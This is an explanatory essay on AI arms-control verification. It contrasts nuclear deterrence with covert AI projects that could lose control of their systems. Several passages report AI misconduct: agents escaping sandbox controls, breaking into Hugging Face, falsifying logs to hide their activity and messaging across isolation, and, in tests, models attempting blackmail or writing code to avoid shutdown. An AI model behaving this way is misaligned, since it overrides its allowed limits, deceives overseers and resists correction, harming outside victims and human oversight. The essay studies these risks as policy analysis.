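# Why nuclear-style tolerance of small treaty violations may fail for covert AI projects that could lose control of their systems

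## The argument in brief and the terms it uses

In nuclear arms control treaties, states limit their nuclear weapons and accept some means of checking on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, concluded a series of these treaties from the 1970s onward, even though neither side could be certain of finding every missile the other might hide. If one side had hidden twenty extra missiles, the other would still have had submarines at sea and other weapons able to survive an attack and strike back. With that deterrent intact, the extra missiles would not have let the cheater win a war or safely threaten one, though the cheating would have done political damage.

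A growing number of experts want agreements like nuclear treaties to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). There is a serious argument that these agreements could not safely tolerate small violations as nuclear treaties do, because a hidden AI project could do harm in a different way. A missile does nothing until someone launches it, and whoever might launch it expects retaliation. An AI project can go wrong while its owners are still building or testing the system. If they lose the ability to correct it or shut it down, the damage may spread across borders although nobody chose to attack anyone. A rival's threat to retaliate is of little help at that point, because there is no decision left for it to influence.

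### The terms

*Verification* is the process by which one party to an agreement judges whether another is complying. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civil nuclear sites around the world, do this when they compare satellite images with what a government has told them about its nuclear activities. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the cheating nation has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage in AI. That deadline is sensible if the worry is that a rival will get ahead, but it is the wrong one for an accident, because people could lose control of the system before the cheater has gained any advantage. *Timely detection* therefore means detection early enough to stop the harm.

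A *covert project* is AI development that a party to an agreement hides because the agreement forbids or limits it. A government might build an undeclared data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, an evasion technique that Wasil and colleagues list. It might also secretly run a larger training job than the agreement allows on machines that inspectors already know about. If no agreement restricts the work, a company that keeps its next model from competitors or an army that classifies its software is not running a covert project.

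*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Proposed limits often apply to *compute*, the computing work that goes into training a system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The frontier moves, so a system that was there in 2024 has since fallen behind, though it is as capable as it was then. A covert project could therefore lag well behind the best open projects and still be dangerous, if those projects' systems are far past the point where they become dangerous.

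To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by changing what they expect to follow. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens a penalty afterwards. The standard example is the missile submarine that survives a first strike and retaliates. *Deterrence by denial* makes the attempt likely to fail. A state that buries its missiles in hardened silos, for example, gives an enemy less reason to strike them. The parties to an AI agreement could use both. Threatening to cut off a cheater's supply of advanced chips would be punishment, while inspecting often enough to halt a forbidden training run before it finishes would be denial. Punishment can work even if the inspectors find the project late, provided the cheater expected them to find it. Denial requires them to find it in time, but it can also work against a government that ignores threats, because the inspectors stop the project itself.

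*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, for example, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by Voice of America. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, which had not intended the break-in or the concealment.

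*Loss of control* is a worse state, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. An example would be a system that had copied itself onto servers its developers could not find, since switching off the original would not stop the copy. The Hugging Face incident was not a loss of control, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and moved to contain them. Misalignment can thus exist without loss of control, but the argument concerns systems that have unintended aims and that nobody can stop.

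Governments have not settled which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. Before the US-China talks planned for November 2026, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, listed this among the questions the two sides had to answer before they could discuss more complicated rules.

### The premises

In these terms the argument has four premises.

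1. Governments could tolerate small violations of nuclear treaties because retaliation limited what cheating could gain.
2. The harm from loss of control does not depend on how a rival responds.
3. A covert AI project small enough to hide could be large enough to cause that harm.
4. The threat of punishment would not reliably prevent such projects.

The conclusion is that the parties to an AI agreement cannot tolerate even small undetected violations, and that verification needs different goals from those used in nuclear agreements.

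Premise 1 is a historical claim, included to explain why tolerating small violations was reasonable for nuclear treaties. By itself, it gives no cause for alarm about AI. Without it, a critic could point to decades of arms control with imperfect verification and ask why AI should need anything better. The explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Governments may have tolerated some cheating because they could do no better, or because they wanted a treaty for political reasons. The contrast between the two technologies would then lose some of its force, but the danger described in the other premises would remain.

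In the claim that harm does not depend on a rival's response, "response" means what a rival would do to punish the cheater or offset its gains, such as retaliating or building more weapons. It does not include help with containing a runaway system, which other states might well be able to give and which could make a large difference. Premise 2 also does not specify how likely a loss-of-control accident is, so someone can accept that the balance of power would not affect the harm and still think such an accident very unlikely.

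Premise 3 is the most vulnerable to new technical evidence. If every dangerous system needed a site with the power supply of a city, satellites and electricity records would probably reveal it, and any project that escaped notice would be too small to matter. Nuclear-style tolerance would then be safe for AI too, although for a different reason. The premise therefore holds only if some projects that inspectors could miss could also do the harm. The range of such projects depends on the inspectors as well as on the technology. Wasil and colleagues caution, for instance, that rough measurements of a site's energy use may catch only large violations, and finer measurements would reduce the range of projects that could escape notice.

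The word "reliably" matters in premise 4's claim about punishment. A government that expects an accident to harm its own population has a reason not to start a covert project, and the prospect of sanctions or sabotage gives it another. These reasons may be enough to deter most governments most of the time, but the premise holds if they do not deter all of them. A leader will not fear an accident if his engineers have assured him that the system is under control, and he will not fear sanctions if he is confident that the project will stay hidden.

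Even if all four premises are true, they only describe how the risk arises. Concluding that it "cannot be tolerated" also requires a judgement about how much is too much, and at least a rough way of measuring the risk.

### Residual risk

The risk that remains from cheating once an agreement is in force is the product of three chances:

residual risk = chance that someone cheats × chance that nobody stops the project in time × chance of catastrophe if nobody stops it

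These chances all cover the same fixed period, say ten years. Each assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the middle one is the chance of failing to stop a project that exists. If inspectors find an illegal training run but it continues for six months while the governments concerned argue, it does not count as stopped.

Suppose, using invented figures, that over ten years there is a 20 per cent chance that someone cheats, a 50 per cent chance that nobody stops the project in time, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody does. The residual risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a hundred. If the inspectors missed every violation, it would rise to one in fifty.

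In the hidden-missile case, the chances of cheating and of escaping the inspectors are the same, but retaliation keeps the last factor very low. If a small undetected violation has one chance in 10,000 of ending in nuclear war, the residual risk is one in 100,000. With no working inspections it would be one in 50,000. Better inspection halves the risk in both cases, but the risk from the missiles was already very small. The case for tolerating small violations depends on the last factor staying low for reasons unrelated to inspection.

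Each premise concerns one of the three chances that are multiplied together. Retaliation kept the chance of catastrophe low for missiles (premise 1) but does not do so for AI (premise 2). If a dangerous project can be small, the chance of missing it stays well above zero (premise 3). If threats are unreliable, the chance that someone tries also stays well above zero (premise 4). The product is small whenever any one of the three chances is close to zero, so a person who thinks small AI violations are tolerable only has to show that one of them is. The case against tolerance needs all three to be appreciable at once, which is a lot to show, although a large enough catastrophe would make even a low product hard to accept.

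The expression is crude in some respects. It treats cheating as a single event, but many parties might cheat. If ten of them each brought an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total would be about 9.6 per cent. The factors also influence one another. Better inspection lowers the chance of missing a violation, and it should also lower the chance of cheating by discouraging some governments from trying. The expression also leaves out the risk that states would run with no agreement. An agreement with a worrying residual risk could still be far safer than none, so states cannot decide whether to sign from this number alone.

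### The position in December 2026

No binding, verified international agreement limits frontier AI. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026) and agreed that month on a channel for reporting incidents, but neither step restrains what either country may build. A War on the Rocks analysis (2026) points out that these arrangements are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. It also finds little interest among the great powers in new arms control of any kind after New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February.

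According to the American account of the September summit, the two countries would discuss AI again by November. Presidents Trump and Xi did so when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Even a written commitment of this kind would cover how armed forces use AI, not a loss of control during development. The formal round of the dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting, and both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the site of Taiwan's United Daily News. Whether the officials met that day remains unconfirmed.

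## Why nuclear treaties could tolerate small violations

The American record is a good test of premise 1 because officials have to persuade the US Senate, which must approve treaties, that each one is verifiable. Those officials never promised to catch every violation. Woolf explained in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress, that no treaty is 100 per cent verifiable and that each one carries some risk that cheating will go unnoticed.

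### The standard that officials used

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a *militarily significant violation* early enough to respond and offset the danger. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the military balance when nobody responds in time.

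Nuclear treaties could tolerate small violations as long as the other side had time to detect and offset them before they mattered. Suppose that 200 extra missiles would give a cheater a real advantage and that its hidden factory can build 20 a year. The other side then has ten years to find the factory and cancel out the advantage. If building the response takes four years, inspectors can miss the first 120 missiles and still leave enough time, and they could miss more if the response were faster.

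The Reagan administration considered this standard too lax. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would be harmed politically if Moscow seemed to break treaties at will. They asked for "effective" verification, which also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards looked much the same once officials were testifying for their own treaty. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force without the United States getting some sign of it. He defined effective verification as detecting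 a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates applied the same test to New START in 2010. That treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting every warhead on a long-range missile and one for each heavy bomber. At a Senate hearing in July, Pentagon officials testified that even large-scale Russian cheating would be of little military concern, and Senator John McCain reacted with disbelief. To settle such doubts, Gates wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he and the military leadership had concluded Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way even if it tried, according to an Associated Press report on the Fox News site (2015).

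Gates gave two reasons, the treaty's inspections and the survivability of American forces, and spent most of his explanation on the second. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia had, and extra Russian warheads would make only a marginal difference to the survival of American land-based missiles. If Russia did cheat, the United States could put more submarines and bombers on alert and load more warheads onto them. The argument about submarines holds even if inspectors never detect a violation. In *Congressional Testimony on the New START Treaty*, Gottemoeller (2010), the treaty's chief negotiator, likewise said that the official assessment rested in particular on submarines and bombers that even large-scale cheating would not affect.

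Inspections still limited what Russia could hide at its declared bases. New START allowed ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and at a missile base inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. Suppose Russia had 500 such missiles and put an undeclared warhead on each of 150. The chance that ten missiles picked at random would all match their declarations is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent, so inspectors would very probably find a discrepancy within a year. With undeclared warheads on only 15 missiles, the chance of ten clean results is 0.97^10, or about 74 per cent. Such sampling will probably catch large violations but can easily miss small ones, which is acceptable only if the small ones do no harm. It also cannot detect violations involving missiles kept away from declared bases.

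In premise 1, tolerating small violations means signing a treaty knowing that some might escape notice. Officials did not mean that they would accept violations they found. The Washington Times (2010) reported testimony by James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, that cheating would not affect American submarines but would be unacceptable.

### Krass and the Heritage critics

In a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass argued that a verification system could work only if it judged violations by their military significance. He thought that inspectors who try to guarantee they will detect every violation collect too many ambiguous signs, and that the resulting suspicion destroys the confidence a treaty is supposed to build. Governments that treat all violations as equally serious, as if a treaty were a commercial contract, worsen the political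 tension between them until the agreement collapses.

Krass also believed that quarrels about verification were often really about military doctrine. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations had reported good Soviet compliance with SALT, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. Krass attributed the difference to how much each side valued a small lead. Officials who thought marginal changes meant little when both arsenals were already huge could accept a few undetected missiles, but those who saw value in even a slight superiority could not.

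Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought the Soviet record had already discredited the relaxed verification standards of the 1970s. Supporters of those standards had assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations, that breaking so important a treaty would be irrational, and that a secret advantage would be too small to matter. They had also assumed that watching Soviet forces amounted to detecting cheating, and that a joint commission would settle complaints. Dewey rejected all of these assumptions and pointed mainly to two violations. The Soviet Union had developed a new mobile missile, the SS-25, despite SALT II, and had built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences.

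The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outwards, since a radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors against incoming warheads. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood some 465 miles from the nearest border. According to Dewey, American intelligence took about 18 months to find it because nobody knew to look there. A country that could shoot down a retaliatory strike would have much less to fear if it cheated, so this kind of violation matters more than a few extra missiles.

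One radar was a long way from a working national defence, however, and American diplomatic pressure eventually led Moscow to dismantle it, as Thielmann recounts in *New START Verification* (2010). The Heritage paper was right that the prospect of detection had not deterred the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union's massive violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification provisions, is stronger evidence for the same point. The paper's case that the violations were significant is weaker, since neither the missile nor the radar gave Moscow a way to escape retaliation. The United States could argue over Krasnoyarsk for years because its submarines could retaliate whatever the outcome.

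Critics had a stronger objection to the phrase "in time to respond". Woolf notes that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing even about violations it detected, because they thought it lacked the weapons or the political will. If they were right, early detection would have been of little use. Survivable forces partly solve this problem, because a submarine already at sea needs no new decision by Congress. They do not remove the risk that a cheater who goes unpunished will try something larger.

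The same issues came up in the debate over New START. John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory, told senators that the treaty's verification would be "inadequate for the next 10 years", according to another report in The Washington Times (2010). In testimony that the Heritage Foundation published, a critic of the treaty warned that cutting the number and variety of American weapons could make the whole force less credible and resilient. That critic and Gates disagreed about whether the planned force was strong enough, but both judged the treaty by the forces that would remain.

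### The same 150 warheads at three different limits

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much depends on those forces. Two states, A and B, have agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads each. A secretly keeps 150 more, away from its declared bases. B has 400 of its warheads on submarines at sea and the other 1,150 on land, at places that A knows. In the worst case for B, A strikes first with all its warheads, and each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the one B warhead at which A aims it.

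If A has kept to the limit, it can fire one warhead at each of the 1,150 land targets and a second at 400 of them. On average, 166 land warheads survive (750 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.04), so B has 566 left, including those at sea. With the 150 hidden warheads, A can fire a second warhead at another 150 targets. That destroys 24 more warheads on average and leaves B with 542. So small a reduction would not persuade any sane government to start a nuclear war.

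The 400 at sea survive in both cases because A does not know where to aim. Firing blindly would hardly help. If each warhead destroyed any submarine within five kilometres, 150 warheads would cover about 12,000 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of one per cent of a patrol area of five million square kilometres.

If each side is limited to 100 warheads, A's 150 hidden warheads outnumber B's whole arsenal. Suppose B keeps all of its warheads on land and A attacks first. If A has complied, it fires all 100 of its warheads and destroys 80 of B's, leaving B with 20 to fire back. If A has the extra 150, it can fire two at each target, leaving B with 4 on average and A with 50. A might never need to fire them, because B's leaders can work this out too and may give way in a crisis.

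| Limit for each side | Where B keeps its warheads | B's survivors if A complies | B's survivors if A hides 150 | What A has left after striking with the hidden 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 400 at sea, 1,150 on land | 566 | 542 | 0 |
| 100 | 26 at sea, 74 on land | 37 | 29 | 102 |
| 100 | all on land | 20 | 4 | 50 |
| 0 | none | no attack possible | 0 | 150, with nothing to attack |

B does better in another case in the table, where it keeps 26 of its 100 warheads at sea, about the same share as before. Those 26 survive whatever A has hidden, and 26 warheads on cities would be a catastrophe for A, so low limits do not make cheating decisive by themselves. They do leave less room for bad luck. All 26 might be on one submarine, and if it broke down or an enemy found it, B would have about three warheads left after the attack. At a limit of zero, B has no submarine to rely on, and A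 could threaten it with ten hidden warheads almost as well as with 150.

Monitoring errors of roughly this size have occurred. Dewey reports that in 1986 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that they could not locate 36 Soviet launchers for the SS-20, a mobile missile. With three warheads on each missile, that is 108 warheads. This is less than 2 per cent of the 6,000 that the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) later allowed each side, but it would exceed a full legal arsenal under a limit of 100.

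### Low numbers and zero

Thomas Schelling, one of the main theorists of nuclear deterrence, doubted that inspectors in a disarmed world could find hidden bomb material. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) pointed out that enough plutonium for one weapon would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought that only fear of a whistle-blower could make success in hiding it at all doubtful. He argued that a responsible government would therefore keep some material in reserve, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

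In a crisis, each of these states would rush to rebuild its nuclear weapons. Schelling expected that the first to get a few might use them against its rivals' laboratories and stockpiles, or threaten to use them unless the rivals let its inspectors in to dismantle everything. He thought it might instead strike the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. He also considered deterrence without weapons, in which every state promises to rearm as soon as it sees another do so. But an enemy that already had weapons could attack while a state was rebuilding, even if that took only a few weeks. The United States needed about five years to make its first two bombs, and Schelling guessed that India might need a few weeks or less.

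By his account, the United States spent a couple of decades, beginning seriously in 1957, making its nuclear forces able to survive an attack. It gave up early missiles that an enemy could easily destroy, spread newer ones out so that no single warhead could hit two of them, and gave the navy a larger role. Much of this was in place by the time of the SALT agreements in the 1970s. A treaty with the same weak monitoring would have been far riskier in the mid-1950s.

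Schelling specifically feared a world with zero nuclear weapons. He welcomed substantial cuts in the Russian and American arsenals and thought they would make the world calmer. The literature on low numbers covers the range between such cuts and zero, where states still have weapons but too few to be confident that enough would survive an attack. Charles Glaser calls this problem "the instability of small numbers" in the title of an essay that Schelling cites.

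The naval treaties between the world wars show what cheating can do when no such deterrent exists. They limited the size of warships but, as Thielmann points out, gave the parties no reliable way to check compliance. Japan and Germany built ships well over their allowance. The extra tonnage gave them more fighting power, and no navy had a hidden force that would make that advantage irrelevant. Weak enforcement was also to blame, so the episode does not show the effect of missing deterrence alone.

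Some experts do not accept that verification has to become stricter as arsenals shrink. Krass noted in the SIPRI book that large arsenals and deep suspicion had historically gone together, so he expected states that were really disarming to trust each other more and need no more checking than before, possibly less. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, made a similar argument in reply to Schelling. It said that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, and that the world would not reach zero nuclear weapons until those two were on better terms.

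Both replies make cheating by governments look less likely, which lowers the first factor in the previous section's multiplication. They leave the last factor, the chance of catastrophe from a missed violation, as high as Schelling feared. The replies may be right about the years in which states disarm. But relations can worsen again after the weapons are gone, and then one hidden stockpile could decide a war. Krass's own case for military significance also started from arsenals "already at high levels", which disarmament would remove.

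Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, expected the demands on inspectors to grow. No treaty had limited warheads in storage, and he thought deep cuts would almost certainly require states to declare how many warheads they produced, stored and dismantled. Deep cuts would probably also require challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a suspicious site. Even then, he wrote, nobody could certify with complete confidence that no illegal weapon existed anywhere in the world.

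A total ban does have one advantage for verification, which is that a single missile proves a violation. If a treaty allows 33 missiles, inspectors have to work out whether the one they found is legal. Dewey and Krass both made this point, though they disagreed about much else. A ban is therefore the easiest limit to check, but if it covers all nuclear weapons, it is also the limit where a mistake about compliance is most dangerous. The INF Treaty could ban one class of missile without that danger because both countries kept thousands of other warheads.

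### Politics and the limits of monitoring

Deterrence explains why a missed violation would do little harm, but it only partly explains why governments accepted the verification they had. In the 1970s they often had no choice. The SALT agreements limited launchers rather than warheads because satellites could see launchers, while counting warheads would have required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow refused. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require. Negotiators thus avoided some undetectable violations by leaving activities that were hard to verify out of the treaties.

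States also had secrets to protect, including those on which retaliation depended. Each side needed to know how many missile submarines the other had, but Thielmann observes that a side able to track submarines and mobile missiles continuously could also destroy them. States accepted some uncertainty about each other's weapons because perfect monitoring would have undermined the ability to retaliate that made imperfect monitoring safe.

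Politics also mattered, most visibly in the 2002 Moscow Treaty. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. The treaty had no verification provisions, and neither side had the means to confirm the other's count. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that neither country had an interest in evading the limits, because both had already decided to make the cuts. He added that Washington no longer sized its forces against Russia's, so even a Russian violation would give it no reason to build more. A large American arsenal still supported this confidence, but Rumsfeld's stated reason was that the countries were no longer enemies.

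Supporters of New START also compared it with having no treaty. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, whom Gottemoeller quoted to the Senate, said the choice was between this treaty and no agreed way to verify Russia's strategic forces. A treaty can be better than no treaty even if some undetected cheating is dangerous.

Premise 1 therefore correctly explains what made tolerance defensible, but only partly explains why governments were tolerant. Large forces that could survive an attack made small violations nearly harmless. Without those forces, the same violations could have been decisive, so decades of imperfectly verified nuclear treaties do not show that imperfect verification is safe in general. Parties to an AI agreement may also have to accept weak monitoring because they can get nothing better, whether or not a missed violation would be harmless.

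## Why an AI accident does not depend on a rival's response

Premise 2 is that the threat of retaliation, which made hidden missiles nearly harmless, gives no protection against an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Following one hidden project from the laboratory to the harm helps check this claim, because the project could hurt other countries in three ways.

### Deliberate use, misuse and loss of control

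Suppose that state A secretly trains an AI system that an agreement forbids, and that state B is its main rival.

A's leaders could use the system deliberately to dominate B. For example, if it found weaknesses in B's military networks, A could threaten to shut those networks down unless B made concessions. But A's leaders would first have to decide to make the threat, and they would consider how B might respond. If B's submarines could still destroy A's cities, A's leaders might well decide against it. B's deterrent therefore helps whether or not its inspectors ever find the project. That protection could weaken. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn of AI capabilities that undermine deterrence and tempt states to strike first. Even then, A's leaders would still have to decide to cause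 the harm.

Somebody else could also get hold of the system and misuse it. A trained model is a set of files, and a criminal or terrorist group that copied them might use the model to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. B's threats against A would not deter the group, though they might persuade A to guard the files better. Threatening the group directly may also fail, because B may not know who the thieves are, and a group without territory has little to lose. If the thief is another government, B can threaten that government once it knows, and the case is again one of deliberate use.

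Thieves can sometimes copy an AI model without stealing its files. Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese start-ups used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude model. Nobody could do this to a covert system with no public accounts, though spies and careless staff would remain a danger.

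Finally, A's own engineers could lose control of the system. While they test it on difficult tasks, it acts outside its limits, and they either do not notice or fail to stop it. Copies spread to other computers, and the damage reaches B. People in A make decisions along the way, such as how fast to work and which safeguards to install, but nobody decides to harm B, which is the choice B's threat to retaliate is meant to deter.

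B also cannot offset the harm afterwards by adding to its forces. In the earlier example with 1,550 warheads on each side, B still had 542 after A's worst possible attack. Those warheads would have no useful target in an AI accident, and some copies of the AI might be running in B's own data centres.

Premise 2 covers only what happens after control is lost. Before then, threats may discourage A from starting the project (premise 4) or make A more careful. Rivalry can also make an accident more likely, because engineers who fear that a competitor will overtake them have a reason to cut their tests short.

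Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider loss of control the worst of the dangers. They think humanity could probably survive wars, cyberattacks and oppression carried out with AI tools, but that systems able to disempower people permanently would plausibly lead to human extinction. Premise 2 also holds for less extreme accidents. One that wrecked hospitals and banks in a dozen countries would depend just as little on B's submarines.

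### False alarms and nuclear accidents

Nuclear weapons can also cause disasters that nobody intended, so the contrast with AI may be less sharp than it looks. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. If he and his superiors had believed it, they might have retaliated against an attack that had not happened. Deterrence does not protect against such a mistake, because the forces kept ready for retaliation would themselves start the war.

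But a false alarm causes harm only if someone responds to it. If the Soviet Union had done nothing that night, nothing would have happened. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by giving leaders better information and more time, and by setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Restraint does not end a loss of control over an AI system, because the system keeps running while everyone waits.

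An accidental nuclear explosion is a closer parallel. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Neither exploded. If one had, nobody would have chosen the explosion, and nothing Moscow did could have made it smaller. Premise 2 would have been true of that bomb. The damage would still have been limited, because a bomb explodes once and does not copy itself.

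Hidden missiles also add little to this kind of danger. If two states may each deploy 1,550 warheads and every warhead carries the same small chance of an accident, one state hiding 150 more raises the total chance by about 5 per cent. A hidden AI project may add much more proportionally, especially if the agreement prevents others from training dangerous systems. If ten companies are openly training such systems, one equally dangerous secret project raises the risk by about a tenth. If the agreement has stopped all other such training, the secret project accounts for all the remaining risk.

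### Igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a danger that no rival could have affected. Some of its physicists asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere, which would have killed Germans and Americans alike, whatever Germany did. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this "the ultimate catastrophe". The United States was racing to get the bomb before Germany, but according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take the chance.

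The physicists ruled the danger out by calculation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up one version in August 1946, a year after the first test, so the wartime reasoning may have differed in detail. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release at each temperature with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that made ignition more likely, such as counting every close collision between fast nitrogen nuclei as a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so a burning region would cool before it could ignite the air around it.

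The 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" found that a nuclear explosion was unlikely to start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. But the margin of safety narrowed as the temperature rose, and the report called for more work because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

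AI developers cannot do a comparable calculation. The physicists had to consider only a handful of nuclear reactions and check one quantity. Scher and colleagues point out that automated training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers inside a model, and that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. A's engineers could therefore sincerely report that their system was under control and be wrong, with no simple way for anyone to check. This does not make a disaster likely, and plenty of useful technology comes without a proof of safety.

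Secrecy makes it harder to check whether a project could cause an accident. Early in 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who was not a nuclear specialist, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea, and his letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Bridgman was wrong, but he could raise the concern only because the bomb was no longer secret. Few people outside a covert AI project would know enough about it to raise a similar concern.

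### Technologies that destroy by bad luck

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this kind of danger a general category in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), which considers whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world had much stronger policing and global governance. The category, "Type-0", covers technologies with a hidden risk whose discovery leads by default to "inadvertent civilizational devastation". His example is a physics experiment that sets off a process converting ordinary matter into strange matter, an exotic form, and destroys the planet. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of the paper, explains that "inadvertent" here means bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate.

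*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contrasts Type-0 vulnerabilities with "Type-2a", or "safe first strike", in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Forces that can survive a first strike are a remedy for Type-2a because they make striking first unsafe for the attacker, but they don't help with Type-0, where nobody launches a strike.

Frontier AI fits the Type-0 definition only in part. Its danger is hardly hidden, because the people who build it often talk about it. The main dispute is whether disaster is the default outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with techniques similar to current ones would lead to human extinction, but many experts who worry about AI think extinction is much less likely than that. Premise 2 requires only that the harm be inadvertent.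 A technology that caused a catastrophe one time in a hundred would fall outside Bostrom's definition, but the harm would still not depend on a rival's response.

### Systems that affected outsiders before their release

The argument also depends on a system being able to hurt people outside the project while its developers are still working on it. Until 2026 the evidence came mostly from staged tests. Goldstein describes an Anthropic model that tried blackmail in a 2025 safety test after learning that it would be shut down, and an OpenAI model that wrote code to avoid being switched off. Both behaviours were worrying, but neither affected anyone outside the tests.

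*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking skills. The models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and, after that, Hugging Face's. Most of this was done by an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attackers, about 700 agents, came from a group of roughly 1,200 that should have been isolated from one another but were exchanging messages.

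The harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face, copied some private test data to a public page, and reached other companies. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. It began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July and later quarantined the model.

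No foreign threat would have prevented the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. Better monitoring might have, since OpenAI believes that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. An internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, almost eight weeks before the alert that led to the shutdown. OpenAI was well funded and ran its tests openly enough to invite outside investigators in afterwards. A secret project might have fewer people watching, and its staff would find it harder to ask for help.

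If the victim of an AI accident takes it for a deliberate attack, its response could add a war to the original harm. The attack on Hugging Face had begun by 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. More than a week therefore passed before OpenAI could tell the victim. If the victim had been a defence ministry and the agents had belonged to a rival government's secret project, the ministry might have taken the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliated, much as the Soviet Union might have in 1983.

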